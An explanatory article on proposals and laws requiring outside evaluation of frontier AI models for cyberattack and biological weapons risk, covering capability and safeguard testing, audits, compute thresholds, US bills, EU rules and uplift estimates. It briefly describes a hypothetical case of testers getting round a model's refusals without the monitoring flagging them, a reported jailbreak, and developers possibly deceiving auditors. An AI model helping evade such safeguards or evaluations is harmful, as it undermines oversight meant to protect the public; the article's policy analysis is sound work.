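# Mandatory third-party evaluation of AI models for cyber and biological weapons risk

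## What a mandatory outside evaluation is

In a mandatory outside evaluation, the law requires the developer of a frontier model to let outsiders test the model or check how the company handles its dangers. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current ability. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and sell access to them as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most proposals for mandatory evaluation start with the dangers that a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

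A law that covers models "at or near the limit" needs a rule for deciding which models qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually use training compute instead, the amount of calculation that went into making the model, which a developer can count before anyone tests the model. Under the performance rule, a model stops being frontier once the best models are more than a year ahead of it, even though it can still do as much harm as before.

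### Ability, safeguards and paperwork

Evaluating a model means measuring what it does under stated conditions. In a capability evaluation, testers measure what the model can do when no safeguards limit it. Developers train their products to refuse dangerous requests, so testers ideally use a helpful-only version, a copy without the trained refusals. The main American tester is CAISSI, a centre in the US Commerce Department (called CAISI until autumn 2026, and the US AI Safety Institute before June 2025). Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from NIST, the centre's parent institute.

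In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to get harmful help from the product as customers will receive it, despite its refusals, filters, account monitoring and access rules. An audit checks the developer's claims, records and practices against a standard, and may or may not include testing a model.

The terms for outside evaluation are used loosely. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI audit" for assessments that include deep access to confidential information and evaluation of the systems themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for all kinds of outside evaluation. A politician who promises audits may therefore mean anything from a month of attacks on a model to an afternoon of reviewing documents.

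In a hypothetical case, different evaluations of the same model could give very different results. Testers put the helpful-only version of a new model on a cyber range, a closed, simulated computer network on which attacks can be tried. It takes over the whole network in seven of ten attempts, which is an alarming capability result. Other testers then try the finished product. It refuses every plain request for help with a break-in, but after three days they find a way of asking that works, and the monitoring system never flags their account. The safeguards would therefore stop a casual user but not a patient one. Finally, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its published safety policy, in which it promised to run a cyber test before each release, record the result and have a named executive sign the decision. The auditor finds that the company did all of this and reports no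 violations.

All three findings are correct. A reader who had only the audit would think the model was safe to sell, while one who had only the capability result might oppose its release. Opposing release could be an overreaction if better monitoring would solve the problem, but it could also be right, because even good safeguards on a product do nothing once a thief has copied the model.

The US government has already acted on evidence about a model's safeguards alone. In June 2026, another company found a jailbreak, a way around the trained refusals, in Anthropic's model Fable 5 and alerted US officials. The government then issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the order was not based on a systematic evaluation and that nobody had determined that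 Fable 5 was riskier than other models. How serious a jailbreak is depends on what the model can do without its refusals and on whether rival models can be jailbroken just as easily.

### Three kinds of mandate

Proposals to make evaluation a legal duty differ at least as much in the question the examiner has to answer as in who the examiner is, although the question gets less attention.

A government agency can test a model directly to find out what it can do, and perhaps how well its safeguards work. For instance, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a House bill of November 2026 would have the National Security Agency review models before release for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An agency can run the same tests on every company's models and use classified knowledge about real attackers.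 Josh Gottheimer, the bill's sponsor, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to take the agency's place.

An agency test cannot show how the developer behaves the rest of the time. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without ever leaving the company, and that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Sexton worries that an agency with power over releases answers to the White House, which may have motives other than safety.

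In a second design, the government licenses private bodies to assess the developer. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this design, describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcome and competing expert organisations verify that companies meet it. Companies opt in to the system Fathom describes, but a mandate would require them to take part. The proposed US FRONTIER Act calls such a body an independent verification organization, or IVO. An IVO would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

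That is a judgement about a company's protocols, and it can cover matters that no model test would, such as how the company guards its models against theft. Sexton notes that the bill never requires anyone, IVO or government, to decide before release whether a particular model should be blocked, which is what most people assume such a regime is for. The companies would also pay the bodies that assess them, and private assessors would find it harder than government ones to get classified information.

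The lightest form of mandatory outside evaluation requires the developer to hire an auditor. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework includes an annual audit of this kind, alongside a government test. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such an audit tests compliance with the developer's own framework. It can reveal a skipped test or a broken commitment, but it cannot establish whether the developer's public report is complete or its redactions are justified. A developer that committed to little will pass easily. Fathom, which promotes a rival design, considers this the weakest separation between developer and tester of the proposed designs.

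An agency tests the model, a licensed body judges whether the company's rules are good enough, and a hired auditor checks whether the company followed them. Legislators can require more than one of these. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the FRONTIER Act requires annual audits for large developers and adds licensed assessors for the very largest.

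A developer could try to deceive any of these examiners. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. An audit mandated today would therefore provide much less certainty than people used to financial audits would expect.

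### Why cyberattacks and biological weapons come first

One argument for starting with cyber and biological weapons is that an attack on hospitals or power grids, or a deliberately caused epidemic, could hurt a great many people who had no dealings with the developer. The evidence is more developed for cyberattacks. Sexton wrote in August 2026 that the catastrophic outcomes are still theoretical but that the capabilities are already real, especially in cyber.

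It also helps that evaluators can say what ability to look for. They can check whether a model finds and exploits a flaw in a piece of software, and a biologist can judge whether its advice on a laboratory problem is sound. Khan observes that two other commonly listed severe risks, humans losing control of AI systems and AI systems speeding up their own development, have no accepted measurement. She adds that a mandate confined to a few extreme risks is in principle easier to administer, but that evaluators have no agreed methods even for cyber and weapons. A narrow mandate is also convenient for developers, since it leaves out fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

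Finally, governments already employ people who know these fields. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 news analysis, reports that the US testing group TRAINS, which CAISI convenes, draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, among others. No comparable group of officials has spent decades working on, say, runaway software agents. Khan cautions that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements these experts would need to work on models easily are not yet in place.

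Testing a model for cyber risk differs from testing it for biological weapons risk more than their frequent pairing suggests. Because cyberattacks and models are both software, testers can build a simulated network, let the model attack it, and see whether the attack succeeds. They can repeat the attempt a hundred times, then change one condition and run it again. The main doubt is how closely the simulation resembles a real network with people defending it.

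Testers can't build a biological weapon to see whether it works. Instead, they measure whether the model answers expert questions correctly, whether it can help with harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, and whether people do better at such tasks with the model than without it. They then infer the overall risk from these results, and experts disagree about that inference. Because a biological weapon also requires people, materials and a place to work, testers need to measure uplift, meaning how much more likely or faster someone is to succeed with the model than with the best tools otherwise available. Uplift depends on the people as well as the model, and measuring it takes volunteers and months. In cyber, a model may carry out an attack from start to finish with no skilled person involved, so testers can learn a lot from its score alone.

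Cyber and biological results also differ in how safely they can be shared. A tester who finds that a model can exploit a flaw in widely used software can tell the software's maker, who can repair it. A detailed account of where a model would help someone build a biological weapon doesn't lead to a similar repair, and could serve as a guide. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their threat models for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons for this reason, so an outsider who works only from published material will learn little about them.

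### How testing grew without a law

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the US government that they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* singles out biosecurity and cybersecurity. Courthouse News said it was unclear who the experts were or how they would be chosen. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, its director of studies, welcomed the promises as a first step and said binding rules had to follow.

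In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a named tester, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the agreements were not legally binding. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, which allowed testing in classified settings. The institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

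A June 2026 executive order invited developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. In August officials settled the details of voluntary hacking tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the White House did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how it would report the results. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary steps, including the use of internal and external auditors. As of December 2026, Congress had no clear consensus on what a law should contain, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated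 Press, 2026).

Brundage and colleagues report that voluntary tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Critics object to how much these tests depend on goodwill. Sexton complains that a company can withdraw whenever it likes. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer judging its own model also wants to ship it, which puts pressure on its safety staff to sign off early, and that voluntary scrutiny places a burden on careful companies that careless ones avoid. This uneven burden seems the strongest reason to make evaluation mandatory, because the willing companies can't remove it through goodwill.

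Other critics compare AI testing with drug trials and car crash tests. Drug makers run clinical trials under rules that a regulator sets, as Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes. Government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data, whereas CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also criticizes this secrecy, arguing that the public cannot tell what a government approval means when tests are by invitation and results are unpublished. A legal duty would make every covered company take part, but the results would stay private unless the law also required someone to publish them.

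*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* presents the case against compulsory tests, which is that they would slow American developers against foreign rivals. On this view, common tests would be useful, but the market should develop them.

### The steps of an evaluation

Whoever holds the mandate, the work runs in roughly this order.

1. Legislators or regulators settle which models the duty covers, at what moment in a model's life it applies, and what happens after a bad result.
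2. Evaluators write down a threat model, which is an account of who would cause the harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. From it they or the regulator derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt must follow.
3. They choose tests that bear on the threshold, mostly simulated attacks for cyber and indirect measures for biology.
4. They work to draw out the model's best performance with good prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Evaluators call this elicitation. Without it, a low score may reflect only a lazy test.
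5. They attack the safeguards of the product that customers will use. If the developer plans to publish the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, they ask what would remain of those safeguards afterwards.
6. While all this goes on, they contain the tests, so that a simulated attack stays simulated and dangerous findings stay with the people who need them.
7. Someone compares the results with the threshold, allows for error, and decides whether the release goes ahead.

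Before testing starts, someone also has to choose the evaluator and settle its access and pay. These steps and the testing itself have to fit the schedule of an industry that releases new frontier models every few months.

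## Who must be tested, when, and with what consequence

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to let outsiders test their models. An Illinois law, S.B. 315, requires the use of a third-party evaluator. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, but lets developers do this in-house. Most other measures are bills, voluntary commitments, or laws that only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

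State legislators have tried to go further and mostly backed down. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI laws and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, tracks the requirement for an outside evaluator through successive drafts. New York dropped the requirement from its RAISE Act before the governor signed it. California added one to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. Illinois kept its requirement. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, still contains one but is not close to passing. CSIS takes this as a sign that such provisions are fragile once industry opposes them.

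Three bills in Congress would create a federal testing duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, has the most detailed provisions. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler followed with the American AI Security Act on 10 November. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsor the AI Risk Evaluation Act. As Blumenthal describes it in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a federal entity would examine models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, a much wider remit than cyberattacks and weapons.

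None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, that what they will do about AI is unclear, and that the states may move faster.

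### What brings a developer under the duty

Legislators can base the testing requirement on a model's training compute, its developer's revenue or spending, or what the model can do.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving much of the work to a later stage of training. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and most state bills adopted it. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25.

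That factor of ten greatly changes how many models are covered. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The three do not include Anthropic's Mythos, although reports a month earlier that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own had led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Outsiders have to estimate compute from what companies publish, so Mythos may be missing only because nobody had a good estimate. But its absence shows that a regulator can't apply a compute rule using public information and will depend on the developer's own records.

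Revenue tests exempt small companies. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the developer took in at least $500 million in the previous calendar year, enough to afford a compliance department. But a model's ability to help with an attack does not depend on its sales, and a laboratory funded by investors may have a very capable model and almost no customers.

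A spending test is meant to catch such a laboratory. The FRONTIER Act has two tiers above its compute threshold, both based on revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The bill counts spending however the company books it, so a developer can't avoid a tier by reclassifying costs.

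However, a developer has to meet both conditions to enter a tier. A company that spent $20 billion on AI and earned $40 million would not even count as large. It would have to report on its models and on safety incidents, but it would not need an outside audit. Requiring only one of the conditions would close this gap. A May 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, takes this approach. It would cover companies that spend $100 million a year on compute for frontier models or earn $500 million a year from AI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

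A testing duty based on measured ability best fits its purpose, since a model's abilities make it dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a public scale of hazard levels, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. Federal agencies would set the levels and the safeguards each requires, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The text of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers by compute and money, although Saxena describes its obligations as depending on what a system can do.

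If a model's abilities determine whether it must be tested, someone has to test it first to find out whether the duty applies. A developer that runs this first test has a reason not to test thoroughly. The practical solution is to use an easily measured proxy, such as training compute, to decide which models get a first test, and then use the result to decide how much more testing is required. The EU's AI Act comes close to this. It puts light duties on models trained with at least 10^23 operations and heavy duties on those trained with at least 10^25, and the European AI Office can also impose the heavy duties on a smaller model by designating it as posing systemic risk.

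### When the duty applies

The American AI Security Act ties the duty to a model's release, which has the advantage of being a public event with a date. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before they first release it and again before they deploy a substantially modified version. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA.

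A duty that starts at release misses any harm the model does inside the company, where staff and software agents may use it for months before customers do. The FRONTIER Act therefore applies earlier, treating a company as a frontier developer once it begins a training run of the required size. Large developers must send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. For very large developers, the licensed assessor, or IVO, must examine internal use as well as released products.

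Under this bill, any frontier developer that releases a new model must still publish a report on it by the day it is deployed. The report must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part, though outside participation is not required. A developer can also give a model to another company for evaluation without triggering the release duties, which is sensible, because otherwise getting a model tested would count as releasing it.

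Later changes are harder to write rules for. Developers update their products so often that examining every update would mean constant testing. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights (the trained parameters), and adding a feature. If a developer instead trained the model for another month and it became much better at breaking into networks, with no visible change to the product, the definition might not apply unless the result counted as a new model. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria, and it would help if they covered this case.

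### What follows from a bad result

The mildest consequence is a report of the findings by the developer or its examiner, to which officials, customers and journalists can react. Reporting requirements cost little to meet and pass more easily. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while the modest ones became law. But a developer that honestly reports a danger and still releases the model may have complied fully.

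The FRONTIER Act goes further for very large developers. The IVO assesses whether the company's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate, and must report at least every six months. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model may carry more risk than a less useful one and still pass.

The IVO sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections. The IVO has 7 more days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary with this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

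A company that skips one of these steps, or refuses the IVO access, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for every day it continues. The bill sets no penalty for a company that answers on time but plans corrections the IVO considers inadequate. How much power an IVO's finding has would depend on later regulations, not yet written, that specify when corrective action is mandatory.

The power is much clearer in emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes this as a main feature of the bill. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion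 in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several things, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. A final one would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary wouldn't have to act on it.

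The same part of the bill would bar every other official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law when the government used an export control directive against Anthropic in June 2026, the company could have argued in court that the directive was really an emergency order. It might not have won, since the government could have defended the directive on ordinary export control grounds.

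An order to suspend a model also depends on the developer's ability to carry it out. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep a means of full shutdown. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. According to WLRN, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down.

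A bar on release is the strongest routine consequence, and the American AI Security Act includes one with a time limit. The NSA would examine the model itself, whereas an IVO would examine the company's framework and mitigation. The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could generally deploy the model only after implementing the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

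That exception prevents an understaffed agency from blocking a release just by not finishing its review, but it also means that an agency one day late can no longer block the release, however worrying its unfinished results. The exception seems reasonable if the government gives the NSA enough staff to finish nearly every review, and dangerous if it doesn't.

A government can also refuse to buy from companies whose models are unsafe. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies whose models fail a review for cyberattack and weapons capabilities lose eligibility for federal contracts. This penalty would matter far more to a company that sells to the Pentagon than to one that gives its models away.

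### How each instrument chooses

The table sets out the main instruments.

| Instrument | Who or what it covers | Outside examination, and when | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | General-purpose models from 10^25 operations, and smaller ones that the AI Office designates | Evaluation, by the developer or an outsider | Duty to reduce the risk; incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same models, if the developer signs | Outside evaluator, with two exceptions | As under the Act |
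| California S.B. 53 and New York RAISE Act (laws) | Models above 10^26 operations whose developer earns at least $500 million a year | None; the developer discloses whether it used one | Incident reports |
| Illinois S.B. 315 (law) | Developers of frontier models | Third party compulsory | Incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Models above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Annual audit for large developers; for very large ones, also an IVO report at least every six months | Recommended corrections, penalties, emergency suspension |
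| American AI Security Act (bill) | Covered foundation models | NSA review before release and after substantial modification, 30 days plus 30 | No release until the developer implements NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (proposal) | Companies with $100 million a year in frontier training compute or $500 million in AI revenue | Government review before release | Loss of federal contracts |
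| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | Covered frontier models of developers that take part | Government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No licence or permit required |
| White House accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | The six companies that signed | Internal and external auditors | Mainly voluntary steps |

Whether the EU requires outside evaluation depends on its Code of Practice. The AI Act sets four broad duties for the largest models: evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code fills in the detail for developers that choose to sign it. Signatories commit to using outside evaluators unless the model is similar to an existing one already considered safe enough, or they cannot find adequate experts.

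Companies could end up using both exceptions often. New models usually build on older ones, so a developer will often be able to argue that its latest release resembles the last. The fewer qualified evaluators there are, the more often companies can truthfully report finding none. According to CSIS, the provision was contentious even in this reduced form. Companies objected that it went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework."

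US state laws differ from EU law in what they count as a serious outcome, as well as in which models they cover. The state laws concentrate on mass casualties (the recent ones start at 50 deaths) and on damage above $1 billion. EU law also covers violations of fundamental rights, large-scale manipulation and damage to the environment. Both sets of laws cover cyber and biological weapons, so a developer could use much of the same testing for both.

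### One developer under each instrument

A hypothetical developer with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months is about to release a model that took 3×10^26 operations to train.

The model is at three times the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, and the company passes both financial tests for a very large developer, with $6 billion against a threshold of $5 billion and $12 billion against a threshold of $10 billion. If the bill were fully in effect, the company would already have registered with the government, published a safety framework, hired an auditor to check its compliance with the framework each year, and retained an IVO. It would have to publish a report on the new model by release day. If someone later stole the weights, the company would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning of the theft.

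No outsider would have to examine this model before release. If the last IVO report came out the week before, the next might be almost six months away. But under the bill, an IVO must report within seven days if it determines that new capabilities have invalidated its earlier favourable finding, and the Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time.

The IVO system would also take a long time to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. The IVO would then have up to six months to report. If everyone took the full time allowed, the first report would arrive about two years after the bill became law, plus however long it took to license the first IVO.

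The American AI Security Act would produce a different sequence, assuming the model is a covered foundation model. If the 30 days started on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March, or until 30 April with the extension. If it finished on 20 April and recommended stronger account monitoring, the company would generally have to put that in place before release. If the NSA was still testing on 1 May, the company could release the model.

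The model is at thirty times the European threshold for the heaviest duties. To sell it in Europe, the company must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company needs an outside evaluator only if it has signed the Code of Practice and neither exception applies.

The company's revenue averages $2 billion a year, so it would meet the $500 million threshold in California and New York unless its sales had fallen sharply. In both states it must publish its safety framework and disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, though it may say that it did not. In New York it must also report a safety incident within 72 hours. In Illinois, if the law covers it, it must use a third party.

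The FRONTIER Act could end the Illinois duty. It would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for outside audits and verification of catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. The company in this example would then have two outside examiners, an auditor and an IVO, instead of one. A developer too small for the bill's "large" tier would no longer need any outside examination, even if Illinois had required one.

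The voluntary instruments do not require the company to do anything. It could offer the government early access under the June order, and if it is one of the six signatories of the September accord, it has promised to use auditors. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the company would be covered on the basis of its revenue alone if most of that revenue came from AI, and it would lose federal contracts if it failed a review.

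Small changes to the numbers would change these results considerably. If the company had spent $9 billion instead of $12 billion, the FRONTIER Act would not require an IVO, although the model would be just as dangerous. If training had taken 8×10^25 operations and the company had no larger model, the FRONTIER Act, S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply. The EU's heaviest duties still would, because 8×10^25 operations is eight times the EU threshold.

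### Capable models that take little compute

A model may take fewer than 10^26 operations to train because it is weak, or because its developer has found a way to make it strong with less compute. Legislators were worried about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost only $6 million, though CSIS notes that all the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more. New York's legislators responded with a tier for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if they cost at least $5 million in compute, but later removed it. CSIS points out that the tier would have missed any cheap, powerful model made by another method.

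When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

A fixed line could go out of date as methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. The model in the example took 3×10^26 operations. Another developer could match it while staying under the FRONTIER Act's line of 10^26 after about 19 months, and under the EU's line of 10^25 after almost five years. If the compute needed halved every six months, both periods would be half as long.

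By then the best models would be even more capable, but the older ability would be just as dangerous. The developers who reach it later while staying under the threshold are also likely to be more numerous and less well known than the few companies that reached it first.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though cheaper training is a reason to lower it over time. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review whether the threshold should go up, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. The power to raise it is meant to keep the law from covering ordinary models as hardware gets cheaper. If the review found that dangerous models had become cheap to train, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the threshold.

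The bill addresses distillation in its emergency powers but not in its definition of a frontier model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order suspending a model also covers any later model that its developer trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. The definition counts only the compute used to train the model itself and any earlier model the developer modified to make it. A small model trained on a large one's outputs could therefore fall outside the reporting duties and come under the law only after the government had found an emergency.

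Michigan's bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous 12 months. This would include a model whose final training run was cheap but followed an expensive research programme, as may have happened with DeepSeek-R1. It would still miss a newcomer that built on published research and open models without paying for the early work.

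The EU's power to designate a smaller model seems like the better fix, because it does not depend on predicting how someone will make the next cheap model. California considered a weaker version for S.B. 53 but left it out of the final text. Under that version, the attorney general would have reported dangerous smaller developers to the legislature and waited for a new law before covering them. Even the EU's version requires officials to notice the model in time, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to send them the kind of evaluation that would alert them. Officials would have to test such models themselves or pay someone else to do it. If a model's weights are already public, thousands of people could download it before officials designate it.

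## From a feared harm to a measurable threshold

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Before a model is released, an evaluator can only measure how well it does on chosen tasks. So someone has to work out which tasks are relevant to that outcome and how high a score should trigger a response.

AI companies have set thresholds for their own models since 2023. Anthropic describes its original safety policy from that year as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its own "critical capability levels".

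### Who would do it, and what usually stops them

A threat model starts with a specific actor, since "criminals" is too vague to test against. Suppose evaluators worry about a gang of five people with ordinary IT skills and $50,000, who want to shut down a hospital group's computers for ransom. The gang would have to get into the network, take over more of it, reach the systems the hospitals depend on, avoid detection throughout, and do damage that the hospitals can't quickly repair.

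The evaluators then ask where such gangs usually fail. Suppose past incidents show that they often get in, but that security staff nearly always catch them before they reach anything important. A model that can move through a network quietly would help them a lot, while one that writes more convincing fake emails would add little, since they can already get in. So the evaluators pick tasks that simulate the hard steps, such as crossing a test network that has monitoring, and estimate the score at which a model would let real gangs start to succeed.

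The result of evaluating a model can depend on which actor is assumed to use it. An intelligence service already employs people who can cross a monitored network, so the model might only save it some time.

Sometimes the exercise shows that a step depends mostly on things a model can't provide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, notes that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI directs its safeguards mainly at biological and chemical threats, and adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

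The chosen tasks are only proxies for the real steps. OpenAI sets pass levels for its proxy tests in advance. It holds that a low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high score doesn't establish one. This is reasonable, because a model that can't explain a standard laboratory procedure probably can't guide a novice through it, while a model that explains it perfectly may still be unable to help when the novice's experiment goes wrong. After a high score, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as attacks by human experts and outside evaluations, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment".

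### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let p₀ be the probability that the actor succeeds with the best tools otherwise available, and p₁ the probability with the model. Uplift is then either a difference or a ratio:

- difference: p₁ − p₀
- ratio: p₁ / p₀

The ratio and the difference can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that raises an actor's chance of success from 0.01% to 1% multiplies it by 100 but adds only about one percentage point. A model that raises it from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 20 points. If the same number of people attempt the attack in both cases, the second model causes about twenty times as many extra successes.

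For that reason, the difference is the better guide to harm. If N actors make one attempt each, the model adds N × (p₁ − p₀) successes on average. The model could also lead more people to try, in which case it adds N₁p₁ − N₀p₀, where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of attempts without and with the model. Testing the model alone cannot measure N₁.

### Five steps

In a hypothetical five-step attack, the actor has a 0.3 chance of succeeding at each step, and any failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

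| With the model | Chance of completing all five | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.24% | 1 | 0 |
| One step rises to 0.9 | 0.73% | 3 | 0.49 points |
| All steps rise to 0.6 | 7.8% | 32 | 7.5 points |

A test of only the improved step would look alarming, because the actor's success rate there rises from 30% to 90%, but the whole attack still fails more than 99% of the time. In general, perfect help with one step can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p, where p is the actor's chance of completing that step without the model. If p is 0.9, the model can multiply the overall chance by at most about 1.1, and if p is 0.01, by up to 100. Evaluators therefore look for the steps that usually stop people.

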